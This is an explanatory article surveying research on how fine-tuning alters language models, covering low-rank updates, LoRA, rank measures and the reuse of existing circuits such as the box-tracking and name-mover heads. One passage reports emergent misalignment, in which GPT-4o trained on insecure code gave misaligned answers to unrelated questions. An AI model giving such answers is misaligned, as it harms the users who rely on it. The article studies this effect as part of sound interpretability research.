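# Fine-tuning as small low-rank changes to mechanisms already present in pretrained models

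## What does fine-tuning change inside a language model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, declines dangerous requests or keeps to a certain tone. Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups studied how fine-tuning changes a model internally. Most found that it mainly strengthens, weakens or reroutes mechanisms built during the earlier training, and that changes in very few directions are enough to do this.

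### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full, have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026).

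The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as reading from this stream and writing to it. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix and writes by adding the result back in. So at any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it.

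A layer contains two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes something from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at a later one. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the last word holds no information about the building, so attention heads have to bring it there before the model can predict "Rome". The other part is the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the stream at one token at a time. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the stream x:

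x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write an MLP block's output as a weighted sum of fixed "value" vectors. Each is paired with a stored "key" vector, and the better the stream matches the key, the more of the value vector the block adds to the stream. GPT-2 medium, the small 2019 OpenAI model in their study, has 4,096 such pairs in each of its 24 layers. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

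### Weights and training

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. They stay the same from one prompt to the next and change only during training. Activations are the vectors the model computes while producing an answer, and they vary with the input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas most techniques for looking inside a model work on activations.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 days. Everything afterwards took about nine days, including repeated trial runs.

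Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 2,153,716 training examples, totaling 3.4 billion tokens, for the instruction-following version of a related 7-billion-parameter model. That is less than a thousandth of the Olmo 3 pretraining text. Experiments on fine-tuning often use only a few thousand examples.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, while preference training uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a preference training method, DPO, that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, and needs no separate model to score the answers.

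Whatever the method, its whole effect on a given weight matrix is a subtraction:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

This difference is the weight update. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, so ΔW has as many entries as the matrix itself.

### Rank, singular values and LoRA

A matrix can have many entries and still do something very simple. Take this 3 × 3 update:

```
       2   4   6
ΔW  =  1   2   3
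       3   6   9
```

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and every column is a multiple of (2, 1, 3). Multiplying the column (2, 1, 3) by the row (1, 2, 3) gives all nine entries, so the matrix has rank 1. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. In a model, an update like this responds to a single direction in its input and adds a multiple of a single direction to its output. The input (1, 0, 0) produces a change of (2, 1, 3), while the input (3, 0, −1) produces no change because its dot product with (1, 2, 3) is 3 − 3 = 0.

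Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the strengths of those pieces. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix above has one nonzero singular value, 14.

Exact rank, though, is sensitive to small changes. Changing the 9 in the corner to a 10 raises the rank from 1 to 2, even though the second singular value is only about 0.34, compared with 14.66 for the first. Researchers therefore often prefer the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the altered matrix, this is 215 / 214.9, or about 1.0005, which better describes what the matrix does. Real training leaves small stray changes everywhere, so an update from full fine-tuning can have full rank even when a few directions dominate it.

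Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds low rank into the training method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the pretrained matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it:

W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is at most r, which the user chooses before training. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its original speed.

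A 4096 × 4096 matrix, the size used with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, has 16,777,216 entries. At r = 4, B and A have 4 × 4096 entries each, or 32,768 together, which is 1/512 as many. Hu and colleagues also left most of the model's matrices untouched, and with r = 4 they cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the change a model needs to adapt to a task has a low "intrinsic rank". Its good results support the idea that a low-rank update is enough, but they do not show what full fine-tuning does when its updates are not restricted to low rank. Answering that question requires separate measurements.

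### Directions, steering and ablation

The rank of an update doesn't indicate what the update means, so researchers need to know what directions in the residual stream represent to connect the update to behaviour. An activation direction is one along which some property of the text or speaker varies.

Sentiment is a well-studied case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. They gave the model short movie reviews built from a template, some with positive adjectives and some with negative ones. One method took the average residual stream at the positive adjectives and subtracted the average at the negative ones. They then compared the five directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The directions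 had similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another and close to 0 with a random direction. A direction they fitted to just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also separated pleasant from unpleasant passages in ordinary web text.

The same idea extends from the sentiment of a text to the character of a speaker. A trait axis is one or a few activation directions along which a broad character trait, such as malice, varies across topics. The sentiment result alone is not enough to establish whether models have such axes, so this has to be tested experimentally.

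Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference as the model continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote an insult without steering, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

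Ablation means removing a component or a direction to see what depends on it. Researchers may set a component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts, which disturbs the model less. To ablate a direction v of length 1, they subtract from each activation h the part that lies along v, leaving h − (h·v)v. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in a model classifying film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy.

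Deleting anything from a network might damage it, so a result like that needs a control. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) provides one for a similar pleasant–unpleasant axis in three language models. Removing the axis reduced accuracy at reading sentiment, while removing random directions of equal size reduced it by at most 0.88 percentage points.

### Patching and circuits

Ablation is blunt, because one activation carries many things at once: the language of the prompt, its topic, the fact that it is a statement about a place. Activation patching isolates one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, and the landmark example shows it well:

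1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", for which it predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run.
4. See whether the prediction moves towards "Paris".

If patching in an activation changes the model's answer, that activation carried enough information about the landmark to do so. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, a single patch at the word "Tower" in layer 20 changed the answer.

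Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that doesn't show it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that must both work for a third to fire. Restoring either one alone does nothing, so the sufficiency test would miss both. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that, in idealised networks, patching one place at a time cannot detect certain joint effects, and the share it misses grows with the number of places involved. If patching a component has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

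With enough patching, researchers can sometimes identify a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a particular task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B, an early Meta model, sentences that placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. They traced the answer to 72 attention heads. When they replaced every other head's output with its average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as when it was intact. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero. Such a circuit is sufficient for its task, but nobody has shown that it is the smallest sufficient one.

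### Four claims to keep apart

Accounts of fine-tuning often run together four different claims:

- The update is small. This compares the size of ΔW with the size of the original weights. Lee and colleagues, for instance, trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to produce less toxic text, and every weight matrix kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier self.
- The update is low-rank. This concerns the number of directions in ΔW, whatever its size.
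- The update reuses existing mechanisms. Here the evidence comes from circuits and activation directions, compared before and after training. In one version of the claim, fine-tuning adds a wrapper, a small learned transformation on top of an existing capability that changes or hides its output.
- The effects on behaviour are broad. The test is how the model acts on topics that the training data never touched, especially after narrow training, which is fine-tuning on data from a single task or topic.

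None of these properties mathematically implies another. Multiplying the 3 × 3 example by a million makes it enormous but leaves its rank at 1, while adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of a large matrix is a tiny update with full rank. A low-rank update also need not reuse existing mechanisms, since even a rank-1 update could in principle connect an input and an output that the pretrained model never connected. How broadly an update changes the model's behavior depends on which input direction it responds to. If that direction appears only in text about Paris, the update has no effect elsewhere, but if it appears in every conversation, an update of the same size can alter every answer.

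Whether the fourth claim follows from the first three became an important question in 2025, when researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to coding. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) calls this result emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning mostly adjusts what pretraining built, and pretraining built something like a trait axis for malice, then a small, low-rank update from a narrow dataset could shift the model's behavior on every topic.

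## How few directions does fine-tuning need, and how few does it use?

A LoRA update has low rank because the person training it fixes the rank in advance. Researchers have measured both how few directions an update needs for the model to learn its task and how many it uses when nobody restricts it. Unrestricted updates use far more directions than the task needs.

### Training a few hundred numbers

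Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to adjust hundreds of millions of weights. They suspected that a task needs far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has weights, and tested this with a method that Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The method treats all the weights as one long vector θ and computes it from a much shorter vector θ_d, which holds only d numbers:

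θ = θ₀ + P·θ_d

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model and P is a fixed random projection. Training changes only the d numbers in θ_d. Changing any one of them moves every weight in the model in random proportions. All d numbers start at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model.

The estimated intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the test questions right, the target is 76.5%. The task in the MRPC dataset, which has about 3,700 training examples, is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million weights, reached the target on MRPC with d = 207. On QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it needed d = 774. Google's smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. Random directions are unlikely to be the best ones,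 so these figures are upper bounds on the number of directions needed.

Across a wider set of published models, larger ones tended to need fewer numbers, although the models also differed in how they were trained. Aghajanyan and colleagues then pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily as pretraining went on, even though pretraining never used the datasets for those tasks. Since the same tasks took less and less adjustment, this is indirect evidence that fine-tuning reuses what pretraining built.

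The 90% target is lenient because it applies to raw accuracy. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50%, so if full fine-tuning reaches 85%, a model that meets the target at 76.5% has made only about three-quarters of the gain over guessing. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low-rank update. Moving along one random direction in weight space gives every weight matrix a dense random change, which normally has full rank, so training only 200 parameters can produce a full-rank update in every layer.

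Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) pushed the count much lower in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and it reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Since 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. The result depended on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance.

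### How low can the rank go?

LoRA limits each weight matrix separately, so it tests rank directly. Hu and colleagues varied the rank on GPT-3 from 1 to 64, adapting two of the four matrices in each attention layer. WikiSQL asks the model to turn questions into database queries, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
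|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| MultiNLI | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 89.5 |

Raising the rank made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues compared the directions learned by the rank-8 and rank-64 updates and found that only the strongest overlapped substantially. They concluded that the remaining directions may be mostly noise from training. But when they adapted only one type of matrix, rank 1 did worse than rank 4, scoring 68.8% on WikiSQL against 70.5%.

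Rank 1 has also been enough for some safety training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 update to the MLP layers of a 14-billion-parameter model made it safe while preserving its reasoning.

Harder training needs a higher rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model, on about 110,000 programming questions and answers. After four passes through the data, the model solved 36% of a set of Python problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256, which matched the best result of full fine-tuning. When they instead continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the model solved only 22% at rank 256, compared with 26% when all the weights were trained. On maths questions, however, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest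 that English maths problems are closer to the pretraining text than code is. Hu and colleagues had already warned that a small rank would probably fail if the new task were in a language that pretraining had not covered.

### Does the update strengthen what was already there?

Hu and colleagues also asked how a LoRA update relates to the matrix it modifies. An update connects certain input directions to certain output directions, and the original matrix may already connect them weakly. Their amplification factor compares the two strengths:

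amplification = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWV‖

The columns of V are the update's input directions, and the columns of U are its output directions. UᵀWV is the part of the original matrix that maps those input directions to those output directions. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In one attention matrix from the middle of GPT-3, the rank-4 update had a size of 6.91, while the original matrix had a size of 0.32 in the same directions, an amplification factor of 21.5. At rank 64, the sizes were 3.57 and 1.90, a factor of about 2. Hu and colleagues think the update amplifies features that were "learned but not emphasized" in pretraining, and that only a few of these features need a large boost.

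The large factor doesn't by itself show that the update strengthened an existing connection. Four random directions in the same matrix had a strength of 0.02, so an update that built an entirely new connection would have a factor of about 350. The strength of the update's directions in the original matrix is better evidence. At 0.32, it was 16 times the random figure but far below the 21.67 of the matrix's own four strongest directions. The original matrix therefore already had some of the connection, and the update made it much stronger. But these figures describe a LoRA update to one layer of one model.

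### Skill grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, started from models that had already gone through full fine-tuning and asked how much of the change they could throw away. They used a mask γ, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight:

θ_grafted = γ·θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ)·θ_pretrained

The grafted model takes the fine-tuned weights where the mask is 1 and keeps the pretrained weights everywhere else. A short optimisation on the task's data searches for a small mask that preserves performance, without training the weights further.

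Grafting just 0.01% of RoBERTa-base's fine-tuned weights, fewer than 8,500, onto the pretrained model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task with 4,096 examples per class. On one film-review dataset, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%. On tasks that compare two sentences, accuracy dropped by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the same number of weights by how much they changed during fine-tuning worked much worse, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance.

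Grafting worked this well only after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. After training with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, Panigrahi and colleagues found no sparse mask that performed well unless they had penalised the total movement of the weights. A likely reason is that AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so even weights that matter little to the task change a fair amount. The optimiser therefore partly determines how widely fine-tuning spreads its changes, even when the task and the final accuracy are similar.

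### Why measures of rank disagree

Grafting counts individual weights. To count directions, researchers look at the singular values of an unrestricted update, and the number they find depends heavily on how they count.

Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. A common method counts every direction whose singular value is at least 1% of the largest. The cutoff here is 0.1, so all 101 directions count. Stable rank instead divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which gives (100 + 100) / 100 = 2. Raising the first method's cutoff from 1% to 11% would reduce its count from 101 to 1.

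Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared five rank measures on real updates and on random matrices of the same shapes. The random matrices were the differences between two random initialisations of the same model, so they show the value each measure gives for a change with no structure. This baseline is needed because even noise doesn't reach the maximum on most measures. For instance, the stable rank of a square random matrix is only about a quarter of its width.

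The table gives all five for the made-up update and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, after full fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions with answers. "Energy" means squared singular values. The last two columns are percentages of the highest possible rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

| Measure | Made-up update | Instruction tuning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions above 1% of the largest | 101 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
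| Effective rank, from the entropy of the singular values | 89 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 81 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio, from the squared energy shares | 4.0 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The instruction-tuning update looks almost like noise by the first measure but is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by the last, because it has a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, against 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is in the tail. Even the low figure from the last measure is not low by LoRA's standards. In the model's 896 × 896 attention query matrices, it corresponds to a stable rank of about 29, compared with about 226 for noise.

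The same pattern appeared in thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters. The 1% count was 91% to 99% of full rank, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

### Is the shape special to instruction tuning?

The few strong directions don't seem to be specific to learning to be an assistant. Altaf trained the same model on other data with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. The stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia articles and 9.4% for Python code. On a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, the figures differed more, at 2.5% for instructions, 2.0% for Wikipedia and 3.4% for Python, but instruction tuning fell between the other two.

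Preference training gave a similar result. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then again after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of them. The first model chose the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs, and the second did so in 51%, about chance. Their updates had nearly the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%. Training on Wikipedia articles with their words in random order gave the most concentrated update, with a stable rank of 4.2%. On SmolLM2, that training put 21% of the update's energy into a single direction, and nobody has explained why.

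The training data had more influence on where the strong directions pointed. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. Two instruction-tuning runs with different random seeds and data samples overlapped by 0.32, instruction tuning and training on Wikipedia by 0.22, and random directions by 0.04. A few strong directions are therefore a normal result of fine-tuning, and researchers have to look at the directions themselves, not just their presence, to learn what the model learned.

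A small change in the rank of the whole weight matrix also doesn't show that fine-tuning is superficial. Wu and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2025 after finding that training hardly changes the rank. Altaf tested the measure on Qwen3-0.6B, another small Alibaba model, by adding a random update of the same size as the real one. The effective rank of the weights changed by only 0.5%, but the model's score on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

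### High-rank updates and intruder dimensions

Biderman and colleagues had already found that unrestricted updates have high rank in larger models. They measured how many directions are needed to hold 90% of the energy in Llama-2-7B's updates during continued pretraining on code. After 250 million tokens, this number was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. They analysed only continued pretraining, and noted that instruction tuning might use fewer directions. The 54.1% in the table above suggests that instruction-tuning updates also have high rank by this measure, at least in a small model.

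LoRA cannot produce an update like that, yet it reaches similar scores. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest almost always had a close match among the original ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest had no close match. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions, defined as singular vectors of the trained matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

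Intruder dimensions appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but were absent from a version trained on maths at rank 2048. They grew stronger during training. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the model predicted general text much better and lost little accuracy on its new task, which links these dimensions to forgetting in LoRA-trained models.

An intruder dimension is "new" only in a limited sense, because the original singular vectors already span the whole space and any other vector is a mixture of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all of them has a similarity of only 1/64 with each. LoRA turns a previously unimportant mixture into one of the strongest directions in the matrix. This fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that LoRA greatly amplifies weak connections, but it also means that a LoRA update is more than a compressed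 copy of the full fine-tuning update.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The sharpest disagreement is over reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and similar methods. It left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Yet the reinforcement learning updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank, so they used nearly every direction while changing relatively few weights.

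Later that year, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single direction per matrix was enough to recover, on average, about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. They kept only the strongest rank-1 piece of each matrix's reinforcement learning update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the starting model. The same procedure failed for supervised fine-tuning and for distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers.

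The two findings about rank are compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues counted directions, while Cai and colleagues tested what the strongest one does. The made-up update above, for instance, has 101 directions, one of which dominates. The 99% should be discounted somewhat because it is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes whatever the starting model could already do. The scaling also pushes the model further along the main direction than training did. If that direction holds a quarter of the energy, for example, scaling doubles its strength.

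Rounding explains the unchanged weights. Developers usually store these models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning sends a training signal to nearly all the weights, but that bf16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or roughly 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, so training uses low ones and each step is tiny. At a learning rate of one millionth, a typical optimiser would have to move the 0.02 weight in the same direction for dozens of steps before its stored value changed.

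Other measurements support this account. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that most weights look unchanged in 16-bit formats, even more in an 8-bit format, and far fewer in the 32-bit copy that the training program keeps. Altaf saw the same effect without reinforcement learning. In early runs that kept the weights themselves in bf16, between 77% and 98% of them never changed. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that models learn more slowly in bf16 because their weights get stuck, and that rounding up or down at random removes the delay.

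Rounding could also explain another result from Mukherjee and colleagues. They retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same models again. They took this as evidence that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork, but freezing the other weights would make little difference if those weights would never have crossed a rounding boundary anyway.

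Rounding can also inflate the rank, because rounding errors are scattered like noise. Altaf found that the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, left 52% of the weights unchanged. Only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding could produce, yet the 1% count still gave 92% of full rank.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test designed for bf16 and still found that reinforcement learning changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, although the gap was smaller than Mukherjee and colleagues had reported. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 36% of the weights were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found fewer changes after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, whichever reinforcement learning algorithm was used. Smaller learning rates in reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference.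 The evidence for a dominant direction is therefore stronger than the evidence for a special subnetwork, but the dominant direction was found in models trained on reasoning tasks and may not appear with other kinds of reinforcement learning.

### From "enough" to "used"

Successful low-rank training shows that a solution with few directions exists. Full fine-tuning can find a different solution, and the measured updates suggest that it usually does. Biderman and colleagues point out that a high-rank update doesn't mean the task required a high rank. Reconstructing a weight matrix accurately may take many more directions than performing the task.

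A more direct test is to trim a real update and see what the model can still do. Cai and colleagues did this, and found that for supervised fine-tuning, performance depended on many directions. Altaf trimmed the update that turned Qwen3-0.6B into an assistant and tested the model on 300 GSM8K problems. Removing the weakest 17% of directions, which held about 1% of the update's energy, had no measurable effect. Keeping only the strongest eighth or so removed 59% of the energy and lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%. That loss is small, but the original model already solved 59.5% of the full set when its prompt included worked examples, so we can't tell from this benchmark how much of the update's contribution survived.

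The weak directions are also unlikely to be noise. Random updates of the same overall size ruined this model, even when Altaf gave them the same singular values as the real update. The real update has more than half its energy outside its strongest directions, and the model still works, so the weaker directions must at least not cause the damage that random ones do. It is unknown whether they also contribute to what the model learned.

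## Does a fine-tuned model still run the circuits it had before?

To find out whether a fine-tuned model still solves a task the way it did before, researchers locate the circuit for the task before and after fine-tuning and compare the two. The rank of the update is not enough to tell. The two circuits can match in their components, in what those components do, and in the connections between them. A match in one of these respects doesn't guarantee a match in the others, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different ones.

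### Finding the box circuit

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to locate the 72-head box circuit in Llama-7B. Their prompts contained clauses like "The apple is in Box F" and ended with "Box F contains the". Path patching replaces a head's output along a single route, such as from one head to another, so it shows which later components use that output. Ordinary activation patching replaces the output for every later component at once.

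For each prompt they made a scrambled version with random objects, labels and question. They copied one head's output from the scrambled run along one path and scored the damage:

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

Here p is the probability of the right answer, so a score of −1 means that the patch destroyed the answer completely. They started with the heads that affect the prediction directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on backwards through the model. This gave 90 heads in four groups. Dropping those that contributed less than 1% left 72. The table lists the groups in the order in which information flows:

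| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's label in its original clause | Information about that clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | The same label in the question | The position of the right object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last word of the prompt | That position, moved to the last word |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last word of the prompt | The object found at that position |

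The model thus finds the object by its place in the list. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching between two prompts that had no objects or labels in common. One prompt asked about its third box and the other about its first. When they copied the position heads' outputs from the prompt about the third box into the other prompt, the model tended to name the other prompt's third object, which it would not have done if the heads had carried the label or the name of the object. This test confirmed the role of most position heads, and a similar one confirmed the role of all 40 value fetchers. No test established what the structure readers do, so their name is based only on where they attend.

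### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the circuit, unchanged, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna had learned from user conversations. Goat and FLoat had learned from the same computer-generated arithmetic problems, Goat through LoRA and FLoat through full fine-tuning. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's:

| Model | Training data | Whole model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
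|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None added | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (full) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy, and random sets of heads scored at most 1%. The original 72 heads therefore still account for most of the performance on this task after fine-tuning. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, these heads were more accurate than the whole untuned model. The position heads and value fetchers also kept their roles when Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching tests.

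Neither arithmetic model was trained on the box task, yet both improved on it from 66% to 82%. This is an early case of narrow training changing performance on another task through a mechanism the model already had. The improvement probably occurred because arithmetic uses some of the same heads, although Prakash and colleagues did not trace the arithmetic circuit to check. The effect was narrower than emergent misalignment, since it concerned one other skill.

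The 72-head circuit explains only part of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found about 175 heads in each, more than twice as many. They describe the larger circuits as roughly supersets of the original. In Goat, 54 of the 72 original heads reappeared in the same group, compared with about four expected by chance. Five of the original value fetchers are listed in Goat as position transmitters instead, so a few heads may have changed function. The additional heads had the same kinds of functions as the original ones.

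Those additional heads were already useful before training. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's circuit inside the untuned Llama and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. That is about two-thirds of the gain from arithmetic training, without changing any weights. They suspect that some of the replaced heads had been making the right answer less likely. Fine-tuning may therefore have made more use of heads that could already do the task.

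### Cross-model patching

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' outputs produced a substantial part of the gain.

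Copying head outputs between the models could have failed even if both used the same heads, because fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode positions and objects. Llama could use the copied outputs directly, so the encoding must have stayed largely compatible.

The result is weaker evidence about which heads improved. Value fetchers come last in the chain, so their outputs in Goat reflect every earlier improvement, including any in the MLP blocks, which the study did not analyse. Patching these outputs would recover the full gain even if the value fetchers' own weights had hardly changed. The boost from the position transmitters suggests that some of the improvement arises earlier in the chain.

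### Stronger heads, new heads and reversed heads

Training directly on a task gives similar results. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". The model has to predict the final name, which is the one that has appeared only once so far. Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped the circuit for this task in 2022. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, while other heads steer them away from the repeated name. Backup heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers.

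Chhabra and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The gap was 3.55 in the original model, 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. They attribute the growth to three changes:

- Existing heads did their old jobs more strongly.
- New heads joined the circuit and copied the roles of old ones.
- Some backup heads became regular name movers. One of them raised its direct contribution to the right name from 0.4 to 1.8.

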